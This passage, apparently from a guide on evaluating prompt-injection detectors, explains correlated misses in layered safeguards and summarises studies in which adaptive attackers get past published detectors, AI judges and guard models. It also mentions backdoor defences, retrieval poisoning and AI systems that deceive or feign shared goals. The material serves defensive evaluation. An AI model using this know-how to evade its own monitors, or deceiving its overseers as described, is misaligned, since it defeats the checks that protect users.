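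People other than the developer should do part of the search for failure modes. Ami and colleagues found that developers tended to decide what their tools should detect based on what their analysis methods could do, rather than on what a hostile programmer might try. The same assumptions could easily limit the developers' own tests.

Automation can make a search much larger. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates obstacle layouts and runs an automated vehicle through them in a simulator. When the vehicle breaks a safety limit, the system records a previously unknown hazard. But it can find only hazards that the simulator can represent, and the simulator uses a simplified map of the surroundings. Software that generates test documents for the scanner would have a similar limit, so the record should state which file types, languages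 and kinds of instruction the software could produce.

The record should also include how much effort the search took and whether testers were still finding new failures when they stopped. Comparing the lists of two teams that worked separately can give a rough estimate of how many failures remain. Suppose one team finds 12 failure modes, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. If all failures are equally easy to find and the teams work independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 of these between them, so about 4 remain. As with Anderson's planted errors, the true number is probably higher. If only one failure were on both lists, the estimated total would be 120, and neither list would be a sound basis for passing the scanner.

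The search for failure modes has to continue after the scanner is in use. Whenever the company discovers a miss, somebody should check whether it fits an existing entry. If it does, the compensating control may have failed, or attackers may have started to use the condition more often. If it doesn't, it may need a new entry with its own measured rate and control. If several misses that fit no entry turn up within a few months, the company should withdraw the pass until someone has repeated the search.

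## When layered controls make up for a detector's misses

The company in the last section could approve a scanner that ignores images, because other software removed them. With layered controls, also called defence in depth, an attack must defeat more than one measure to do harm. The usual argument for them is that miss rates multiply, so if one detector misses 10% of attacks and a second also misses 10%, only 1% will get past both.

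The multiplication is correct only if the detectors' misses are independent, meaning that the second detector is as likely to catch an attack the first one missed as any other attack. People who make the argument rarely mention this premise, and it is often false.

### Two detectors and one correlation

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two detectors that judge the same attacks, and let an attack succeed only if both miss it. Then

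joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the usual product of the two miss rates. The second adjusts for ρ, the correlation between the two detectors' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors miss exactly the same attacks. For two detectors that each miss 10%, the square root is 9%, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times ρ. The last column of the table assumes 10 attacks a day, as in the earlier examples.

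| Correlation (ρ) | Joint miss rate | Attacks past both detectors per day |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second detector still stops nearly half of the attacks the first one misses, which may well justify its cost. However, the joint miss rate is 5.5%, so it would be a mistake to plan for 1%.

The more layers there are, the more an assumption of independence can understate the chance that they all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in one case out of 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail in one case out of ten, so nine of the techniques add no protection beyond the first.

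A low correlation can also mean that one detector is useless as a backup for the other. When two detectors have different miss rates, they can't miss exactly the same attacks, so ρ can't reach 1. If one misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 10%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.3. At that level, the weaker detector misses every attack that the stronger one misses.

Two controls have correlated failures when they fail on the same attacks more often than chance would predict. This can happen even if they share no parts. Suppose that 80% of attacks are easy to recognise and 20% are hard, and that each detector misses 1% of the easy attacks and 46% of the hard ones. Each detector then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss 4.2% of all attacks, because the hard ones are hard for both. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*,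 Ghanem (2026) traces this explanation to a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for separately written programs.

### False alarms from every layer

If any layer can block a document, any layer can also raise a false alarm. For two detectors with false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ and independent errors, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If two scanners each raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless documents, independently of each other, together they would flag just under 1% of them, or almost 10,000 a day at a million documents a day. The total falls as their false alarms overlap, and would be 5,000 if both scanners flagged exactly the same harmless documents. Ideally, a buyer would want two detectors that miss different attacks but raise the same false alarms.

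The company could instead block a document only when both scanners flag it. If their errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to about 25 a day, but two scanners that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 19%, because an attack would succeed if either scanner missed it. Adding a detector can therefore reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the company combines the verdicts, but it normally increases the other error. A limit of 10 false alarms per million documents has to apply to the whole system, because otherwise each new layer would be allowed another 10 per million.

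### Controls that don't have to recognise an attack

A second detector is one kind of layer. Another kind, such as the cap on payments or the ban on emailing strangers discussed earlier, limits the damage even if the attack goes undetected.

The two kinds of control reduce different parts of the expected harm, which is the number of attacks multiplied by the joint miss rate and the harm per miss. A second detector lowers the joint miss rate, by an amount that depends on how correlated the two detectors' misses are. A restriction on permissions lowers the harm per miss. If attackers find a way of writing that both detectors miss, the second detector no longer helps, but the restriction still limits the harm.

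*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes two AI agent designs built around such restrictions. CaMeL runs an agent's plan as restricted code and checks what the code is allowed to do before each tool call. Progent lets an operator specify which tools an agent may use and with what inputs.

Restrictions can also fail if an administrator grants an exception and forgets to remove it, or if the software enforcing them has a bug. They cover only the actions that somebody thought to restrict. Like the payment rule, they inconvenience some users and can't stop a planted instruction from making a summary misleading, so the company has to rely on detectors or on readers who check the original for that.

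### Separate teams that make the same mistakes

Engineers tested the independence premise on ordinary software long before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and using the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program was a kind of detector, because it had to decide from simulated radar data whether an object was a threat. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and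 compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, a conclusion Ganssle quotes on his embedded software blog. One possible reason is that the students struggled with the same parts of the problem, as they gave surprisingly similar answers when a questionnaire asked which parts they had found hardest.

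The experiment used one problem, and most of its programmers had little work experience, so the size of the effect may differ in other software. But it shows that keeping teams apart isn't enough to make their errors independent. According to Ghanem, two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found many shared failures.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied this research to attacks. They write that claims of independence are "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, they may fail together more often than once in a million. They still see value in diversity. In the software experiments, systems built from several versions were much more reliable on average than single versions.

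They also argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks. An attacker may know what they are doing, but the defender doesn't know who will attack, when or how, and has to reason about that uncertainty.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make layers differ. The simplest is separation, such as having two teams develop scanners without contact. At best, this can be expected to make the scanners' failures independent, and anything that still affects both scanners, including the documents they receive, will tend to make them fail together. With forced diversity, the company requires the teams to use different methods. For example, one scanner might check the text while the other checks what the assistant tries to do afterwards. With tailored diversity, the company finds out where the first layer is weak and chooses a second layer that is strong there.

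A second detector chosen to cover the first one's misses can lower the joint miss rate more than one whose misses are independent of the first's. If it catches every attack the first one misses, the joint miss rate is zero even though both detectors are imperfect, as in the first row of the table above. For a scanner that ignores images, the best second detector may be one that reads only images. It would do badly in a general test because it would miss every attack in plain text, but it would catch the attacks the company most needs it to catch.

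### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang measured joint misses for systems that check an AI agent's actions, such as a command to delete a database, before they take effect. One layer consisted of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The other four were AI judges, language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. Yang ran all the layers on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

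The rule layer missed 13.4% of those 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed 1.4% of the actions. They both missed 1.3%, or 7 actions. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% under the same assumption, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between these two judges' misses.

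Yang also expresses the results as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the rule layer with the judge to about 2.1. These figures are uncertain because the sample had only 560 actions, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6% for the rule layer with the judge, and about 3.5% to 7.4% for the two judges.

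Using a second judge from another company didn't help much. Yang tested a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on two of the three collections of actions. Under a stricter way of counting misses, the DeepSeek judge and an OpenAI model were together worth about 1.3 layers, much like two models from a single developer. Ghanem suggests that models from unrelated companies may share blind spots because developers train them on much of the same public text.

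A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but it caught none of the actions that any combination of three judges had missed. Nearly all of its new catches were actions that every judge already blocked. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself, yet it caught a few that three judges had let through.

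The near-perfect result for the rule layer and the judge needs several qualifications. The project behind the rules had developed or extended them using two of the three collections. The rule layer missed about 6% of the actions that should be blocked in those two, but 53% in the third, which covered cloud services and similar systems. Yang also tried a set of risky commands from another research team. Every layer missed most of these, and the rule layer and the judges were only about halfway between perfect correlation and independence. On the main data, Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but formal tests did not establish that they were independent.

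More importantly, Yang didn't test an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack to get past it. The actions were fixed in advance, and nobody wrote them to defeat these layers. As Yang points out, anyone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to avoid them all. The rule layer would then catch none of these actions, and the joint miss rate would equal the judge's. The measured 1.3% is useful for comparing combinations of layers, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

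The results also depended on how referrals were counted. Instead of allowing or blocking an action, a layer could refer it to a human reviewer, and one judge did this for 47 of the 560 actions. That judge's miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Switching between the two reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Referrals should count as catches only if a reviewer reads them in time and usually gets them right, and Yang had no data on reviewers.

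### Seven safeguards and three meanings of joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attackers that adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot model, and had an automated attacker try to get answers to 100 harmful requests. One safeguard was a guard model, a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers. The others included filters on the wording of a request and detectors that read the chatbot's internal activity. They ran each attack three times.

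An adaptive attacker makes it less obvious what it means for two safeguards to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three meanings that earlier researchers often confused.

| What the attacker does | What counts as joint failure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts made for it | The attacker gets an answer to the same harmful request past both | No pair stood out from repeated runs of one attack |
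| Sends the same prompt to both safeguards | That prompt gets past both | Four of the seven safeguards hardly ever intervened |
| Attacks the assembled system | A prompt gets past every layer | Six safeguards together did worse than separate tests predicted |

The joint-miss formula describes the second case, in which both safeguards judge the same prompt, so it shouldn't use a correlation from the first case. An attacker might get the same request past two safeguards by using a different prompt for each, even if each safeguard would have stopped the prompt that got past the other.

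For the first case, the team needed to know how much correlation to expect from the attack itself. They ran it repeatedly against the chatbot with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded each time. The average correlation between two runs, which served as the baseline, was 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. They then compared the safeguards in pairs, and the correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above the baseline, but by 0.026 at most, while estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. So the team couldn't show that any pair's failures were more correlated than two runs of the same attack with no safeguards.

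The safeguards' failures were still correlated. Independent failures would have a correlation near 0, and these were mostly above 0.5. But given this result, the experiment doesn't show that the correlation comes from something two particular safeguards have in common. Much of it came from the requests. When the team accounted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected chatbot, the average correlation among these pairs fell by 71%.

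The result also doesn't rule out that some safeguards share a weakness. The typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The near-zero correlations for pairs that included the guard model aren't evidence of useful diversity, because the guard model stopped nearly everything in this test and left too few misses to compare with those of other safeguards.

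The second case revealed a more basic problem. When the team gave each safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, two blocked none, a third blocked 7 and a fourth blocked 30. The results for the two that blocked none were perfectly correlated with each other and with the results from using no safeguard at all. A tester should check that each layer blocks at least some of the attacks in question before asking whether two layers fail together.

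In the third case, the attacker faced the assembled system. Without any safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. With all six safeguards other than the guard model, 57% did. This was lower than the 65% for the best of the six alone, but higher than the 47% that the team predicted by counting the requests that had succeeded against all six in separate tests. The team also assembled four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

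Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards. Chance variation in whether attacks succeed could explain much of it. If two runs without safeguards each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, the joint-miss formula predicts that both will succeed on only 67%. Counting only the requests that succeed in every separate test therefore underestimates the success rate, and each added test tends to lower the estimate further. Whatever the cause, a buyer who relied on this calculation would have expected much more protection than the assembled system gave.

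Interactions between the safeguards clearly increased false alarms. When the team tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 requests led to a refusal under at least one safeguard. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some safeguards change the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, so later layers received different input than in the separate tests.

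With the guard model included, 2% of attacks on the assembled system succeeded. But the guard model alone let through 3%, so the other six safeguards added little security that the experiment could measure, while contributing to the refusals. The guard model also did worse against a second automated attacker, which got past it in 19% of attempts with about a thirtieth as many tries.

These were small, old chatbot models, and the attacks were attempts by a user to misuse the chatbot, not instructions planted in documents. The percentages would be different for a current system. When the team repeated the test on Llama 2, a more cautious model, too few attacks succeeded to compare pairs. But the assembled system without the guard model again did worse than predicted, with 6% of attacks succeeding instead of 1%.

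### Fewer assumptions or more layers

Some people think adding layers is often the wrong response to a weak defence. In Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about computer security, one character wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else on the computer. The other, a security professional, asks why she doesn't encrypt the key as well and hide seven keys in seven places. She says that would be silly, and the professional agrees, because an attacker who has found the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other keys will hardly slow them down. The code that hides the fourth key might also contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

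The professional's alternative is to store a one-way hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse, instead of the password itself. The computer checks a password by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file gets nothing the computer would accept as a password. Unlike all seven keys, this design doesn't depend on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

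Yudkowsky allows for layered defences. His professional would still stop outsiders from reading the file, in case the hash turns out to be flawed, and accepts extra defences as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. Yudkowsky objects to using a series of weak defences in place of one that somebody has good reason to trust.

This is a strong argument for limiting damage rather than adding a third or fourth detector. A company that prevents its assistant from paying unapproved accounts no longer has to rely on its scanners to catch every fraudulent invoice. The argument is weaker where no such limit is available. Nobody knows how to make an assistant that reads documents but can't be misled by them, so for misleading summaries the choice is between several imperfect controls and one.

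OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, adds that the attacker's strength matters, because a capable attacker can look for the weakest point of each layer in turn and may get past any number of ordinary defences with little extra effort. A commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers want more than one barrier because even a good one can fail, not to justify weak ones. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so paying for a new layer often leaves less money to strengthen an old one. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on the layer. A cheap restriction on permissions takes little from the scanner's budget, while a second AI judge may take a lot and, on Yang's figures, add only about a third of a layer.

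A further danger is that people neglect one layer because the others exist. Knight and Leveson describe engineers who argued that each version of a program could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting among the versions would make up for it. The same reasoning could make a good scanner worse. Suppose a scanner misses 1% of attacks. The company adds a second detector that misses 10%, and the scanner's developers, now under less pressure, let its miss rate rise to 10% as well. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 1% of attacks, so the second detector has added no protection. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, which is worse than the original scanner alone.

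### Looking for shared failure modes

When there is too little data to measure correlation, people can still ask which conditions would defeat several layers at once. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They listed seven general failure modes and judged which techniques each would affect. These include a system learning to behave well in training but not in new situations, and a system pretending to share its developers' goals.

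Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people in the first, another AI system in the second and a weaker supervisor in the third. Dung and Mai found that these three share almost all their failure modes, and that every condition that defeats the first also defeats the other two. Two other techniques complement each other better. One has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only failure mode that clearly affects both is bad generalisation from training, to which six of the seven techniques are vulnerable by Dung and Mai's analysis.

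They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the existing ones, even if it fails more often. This agrees with Yang's finding that a layer's own miss rate doesn't predict what it adds.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it can't provide a value for ρ. If two techniques share a failure mode, they could both fail under the same condition, but that condition may be rare, and they may not both fail every time it occurs. The ratings are also judgements, and other experts might fill in the table differently. The method works better for detectors, because their failure modes can be more specific and testers can check them. If each detector has a record of its known failure modes, the company can compare the triggering conditions quickly, without running any attacks. For example, two scanners that receive only extracted text will both miss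 instructions in images, however different their models are.

### What a criterion for layers should require

A pass criterion for layered controls should apply to the assembled system. Testers should send attacks through all the layers in their real order and with their real settings, and count how many end in harm. They should also send harmless documents through and count how many the system blocks or delays. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that testers cannot safely calculate either number from separate tests of the layers.

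The criterion should also require evidence about joint failure, so that the buyer knows how much each layer contributes. When detectors check the same input, testers can run every detector on every attack and record the results. Ordinary logs won't contain this information, because a document blocked by the first scanner normally never reaches the second. The testers should report the joint miss rate for each type of attack, say whether a referral to a reviewer counts as a catch, and compare the joint rate with the product of the detectors' individual miss rates.

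Joint misses are rare, so measuring their rate takes many attacks. To be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 attacks without a joint miss, or about 775 if they find three. The result applies only to attacks like those tested. Testing with an attacker who adapts to the whole system raises other problems.

Limits on damage need a different test. Testers should switch the detectors off, or use attacks they know will get through, and check whether the limits hold. If the assistant can't pay an unapproved account even when every scanner has failed, the company can rely on that limit without knowing the correlation between the scanners.

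For the document scanner and a second detector, the company might require that at most 1% of attacks in a named set lead the assistant to take a harmful action, and that the whole system raise at most 10 false alarms per million harmless documents. It might also require each detector to miss no more than 5% of the attacks by itself, so that neither is neglected. With both detectors off, it might require that the system still make no payments to unapproved accounts.

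When either detector can block a document and neither changes what the other sees, their joint miss rate can't be higher than the better detector's miss rate on the same attacks. Until somebody has measured how often the two fail together, the company should use the better detector's rate in its decisions and assume the other detector doesn't lower it.

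## What test results can show about robustness

A detector is robust if it keeps working against attackers who try to evade it. Buyers want to know whether a detector is robust, but testers can only report how it did on the attacks they tried. A perfect score may be partly luck, and it may be a poor guide to attacks that weren't in the test.

### How much of a clean result is luck

Suppose a detector's true miss rate is p and testers run n attacks on it. If every attack has the same chance of getting through and the results are independent, the probability of no misses is (1 − p)^n. A detector that misses 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of a clean result on 300 attacks, and a worse detector has a smaller chance. After 300 attacks without a miss, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the general upper bound:

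p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a disaster has shown only that the risk is probably below 3%.

If a detector catches all 29 attacks in a test, the exact upper bound on its miss rate is 9.8% at 95% confidence, which supports a detection rate of at least 90%. NASA has a method based on 29 detections without a miss for showing that an inspection finds flaws in parts reliably enough. With one miss in 30 attacks, the supported detection rate falls to 85% at the same confidence, according to *Pass-Fail Testing*, a NIST paper on contraband detectors (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009). Testers need 46 attacks to allow one miss and still support 90%.

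The same uncertainty applies to the record of the document scanner's failure on images. The scanner missed 3 of 300 instructions in plain text, so the best estimate of its miss rate on plain text is 1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%.

Small tests that require perfect detection also fail many good detectors. A detector that catches 99% of attacks has a 25% chance of missing at least one of 29. A developer can get a weaker detector to pass by repeating the test. A detector that catches only 90% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching all 29, but if the developer runs the test 20 times with fresh attacks, the chance of at least one perfect result is 62%. A pass criterion should therefore limit the number of attempts or count the results of all of them.

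The usual formula for error bars doesn't work when a test has no misses, because it gives a miss rate of 0% plus or minus 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue more generally in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this kind are usually far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

The 3/n rule fails if the attacks aren't independent. Suppose testers write 300 attacks by rewording ten originals, and the detector gives the same result for every version of an original. The test then contains only ten independent trials, and detecting all 300 attacks shows only that the miss rate is below 26%.

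False alarms are easier to measure than missed attacks. To show that the scanner raises fewer than 10 false alarms per million harmless documents, the company needs to scan about 300,000 documents without a false alarm. It receives that many in about seven hours, and staff have to check only the documents that the scanner flags. At 10 attacks a day, collecting 300 real attacks would take a month, even if the company could recognise them all.

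### Attacks from a different source

The bound applies to future attacks only if the test attacks are a random sample of them. Nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from, so testers use whatever collections they can find. The choice of collection can greatly change the result. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on one benchmark and 2.1% on another.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this effect on classifiers that look for malicious prompts in a language model's internal activity, using 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin kept each collection in turn out of training and tested on it. The chance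 that a harmless prompt outranked an attack therefore rose from 0.4% to almost 9%, although nobody had tried to evade the classifier.

One likely reason is that many of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

Researchers had found the same problem in older security software. Arp, Quiring and colleagues tested Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020, presented at USENIX Security 2022). Drebin caught 96% of the malware when the harmless apps came from Google's app store and the malware came from Chinese stores, but only 85% when all the apps came from Google's store. One of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless was Google's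 own web address. Overall accuracy barely reflected the drop in detection, falling from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in eleven of the apps were harmless.

Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper contained three or more, at least in part. In 90% of the papers, the data didn't properly represent the real problem. In 73%, the developers used information they wouldn't have in practice, for example by tuning a detector on its own test data. More than half the papers assumed an unsuitable attacker. The team contacted the papers' authors, and although only about a third replied, all of them agreed that their paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

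Better sampling would correct many of these errors. It wouldn't help against someone who studies the detector and then decides what to send.

### Attackers who choose what to send

A miss rate of 1% means that one in a hundred attacks drawn at random from a given population gets through. At that rate, an attacker who can make 300 independent tries has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. In the earlier calculation, testers needed the same number of attacks to show a miss rate below 1%. The attacker needs no skill, only a way to tell which tries succeeded, and can then reuse a successful attack.

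A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand, so it can't measure what happens when attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore retested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules, and others to stop prompt injection. The team used three kinds of automated attack and ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. The study later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

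Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In the new tests, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, attacks on a model trained to ignore planted instructions succeeded 2% of the time in a static test and 96% of the time when the attacker adapted.

Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors like the document scanner. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker could revise each attack many times, and an attack counted as a success only if it got past the detector and also made the model behind it do what the attacker wanted, so these figures aren't miss rates.

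The attacker in these four tests could see the detector's verdict and confidence score. Someone who emails a document to a company normally sees neither, but anyone can download the three detectors other than Model Armor and practise on a private copy, so the tests are less generous to the attacker than they seem. The overlap problem also appeared in these tests. Many of the successful attacks looked harmless out of context, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors couldn't have flagged them without many more false alarms.

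They call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers. Even if a determined opponent has an attack success rate of 90%, a detector can still have a low miss rate on the clumsy attacks that make up much of a company's traffic.

An adaptive test can't prove that a detector is robust. A successful attack shows that the detector has a weakness, but if every attack fails, testers know only that these attackers didn't find one in the time they had. On a selected set of cases, the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded every time. A developer who had used only the automated search would have counted nearly a third of those cases as safe.

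Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports tests of current models in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. As a defender, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times but only 66% at the largest budget tested, so either figure would be misleading without the budget.

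Testers can still calculate a confidence bound for an adaptive test, but it applies only to the attacker and query budget they tested, not to a better attacker. If an attacker fails in all 300 scenarios with 150 queries for each, the upper bound on that attacker's success rate in similar scenarios is 1% at the same budget. Even this bound may be wrong, because the calculation assumes that the chance of success stays constant. In the Gemini study, attackers did better when they could record what they learned in earlier scenarios and use it in later ones.

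### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Fomin's ranking score doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But a detector in use needs a threshold, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee good decisions. If a detector gives every harmless document a score of 0.1 and every attack a score of 0.3, but flags only scores above 0.5, it has a perfect ranking score of 1 and misses every attack.

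In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) studied filters for AI systems that look up documents before answering a question. The filters are meant to remove documents that attackers have planted to cause wrong answers. One filter, which they had built themselves, missed none of the planted documents in a medical test. They then removed a giveaway left by the way the test documents were constructed. The filter's ranking score was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its normal threshold.

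A new threshold would have restored some of the filter's performance. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the filter would have missed 32.1%. For the document scanner, however, a 5% false alarm rate would mean 50,000 false alarms a day.

This example shows that a detector can rank documents well and still classify them badly, but not how often this happens. A different type of model, using the same information, missed none of the altered documents. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, only one reported a ranking score, whereas 12 didn't report a false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence used. A pass criterion should therefore require both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the buyer will use, and the developer should fix that threshold before the test.

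### Refusals that the detector didn't cause

When a detector screens requests to a language model, the model may refuse a harmful request that the detector let through. If testers count only how many requests the whole system refused, they can wrongly attribute the model's refusals to the detector.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. Their detectors, called guards, replaced the model's answer with a fixed message whenever they blocked a request, so the team could count the guard's refusals and the model's separately. They tested one text-only guard in three ways:

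- When the harmful request was in an image, which the guard never received, the guard was responsible for none of the refusals.
- When the guard read the disguised text that an attacker would send, it was responsible for 41% to 45%.
- When the team gave the guard the plain request behind the disguise, it was responsible for 99%. No real defender would have that text, but some published test software supplies it to the defence.

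In another comparison, a system with a guard that could read images refused 100 of 100 harmful requests, and the guard itself blocked 99 of them. A system with a text-only guard refused 91, but its guard blocked none. Judged only by how many requests each system refused, the two guards looked almost equally good.

The difference matters when a buyer uses the guard with another model. One model in the study usually answered such requests. Attacks in images succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that could read images.

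A system can be safe even if its detector does nothing, because the model may refuse on its own. In that case, the buyer has no reason to pay for the detector. Testers can find out whether the detector makes a difference by running the same attacks with it switched off. They should also check that the detector receives exactly the input it would receive in use.

### Easy data and old attacks

Researchers often choose tests that need little compute and are easy to compare with earlier work. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defences against backdoors in AI models. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are collections of handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, a much larger and more realistic collection. The five most common test attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. About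 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

Backdoor defences that work on easy data can fail on harder data. Abad and colleagues reran a selection of them on both. Several did well on images of digits, but on ImageNet-1K only one stopped the backdoors without ruining the model's ordinary performance. The others left the backdoor working or made the model nearly useless.

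In the same experiments, BadNets, one of the first backdoor attacks published, still worked 93.8% of the time against one defence. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend testing against simple attacks as well as adaptive ones.

### Examples that nobody can label

Testers can measure all these error rates only if they know which examples are attacks, and for some detectors this is the hardest part of testing. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples needed to test detectors for strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons.

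Misleading behaviour may be just a reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, but the model may have learned only to respond to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers also often produce deception by putting a model in a fictional situation, where it may just be playing a role. Finally, a prompt can change what a model appears to believe, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be honest.

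Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose testers label 100 conversations as strategic deception, but 60 are only role-play. A detector that recognises only role-play would score 60%, while one that recognises strategic deception perfectly would score 40%.

Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around the problem, such as looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, or using its written reasoning to label examples. They expect these to help but not to be enough. Their argument shows that current tests can't establish how well deception detectors work, not that the detectors fail.

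Planted instructions are easier to label, but the pass criterion should specify whether instructions that site owners write to protect their own content count as attacks. Testers also have to decide whether each attack succeeded. Many use another AI model to judge this, but that model can be fooled too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

### How strong should the test attacker be?

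Some researchers think that adaptive tests assume an unrealistic attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defending image classifiers mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They asked researchers to describe what real attackers want and what limits them.

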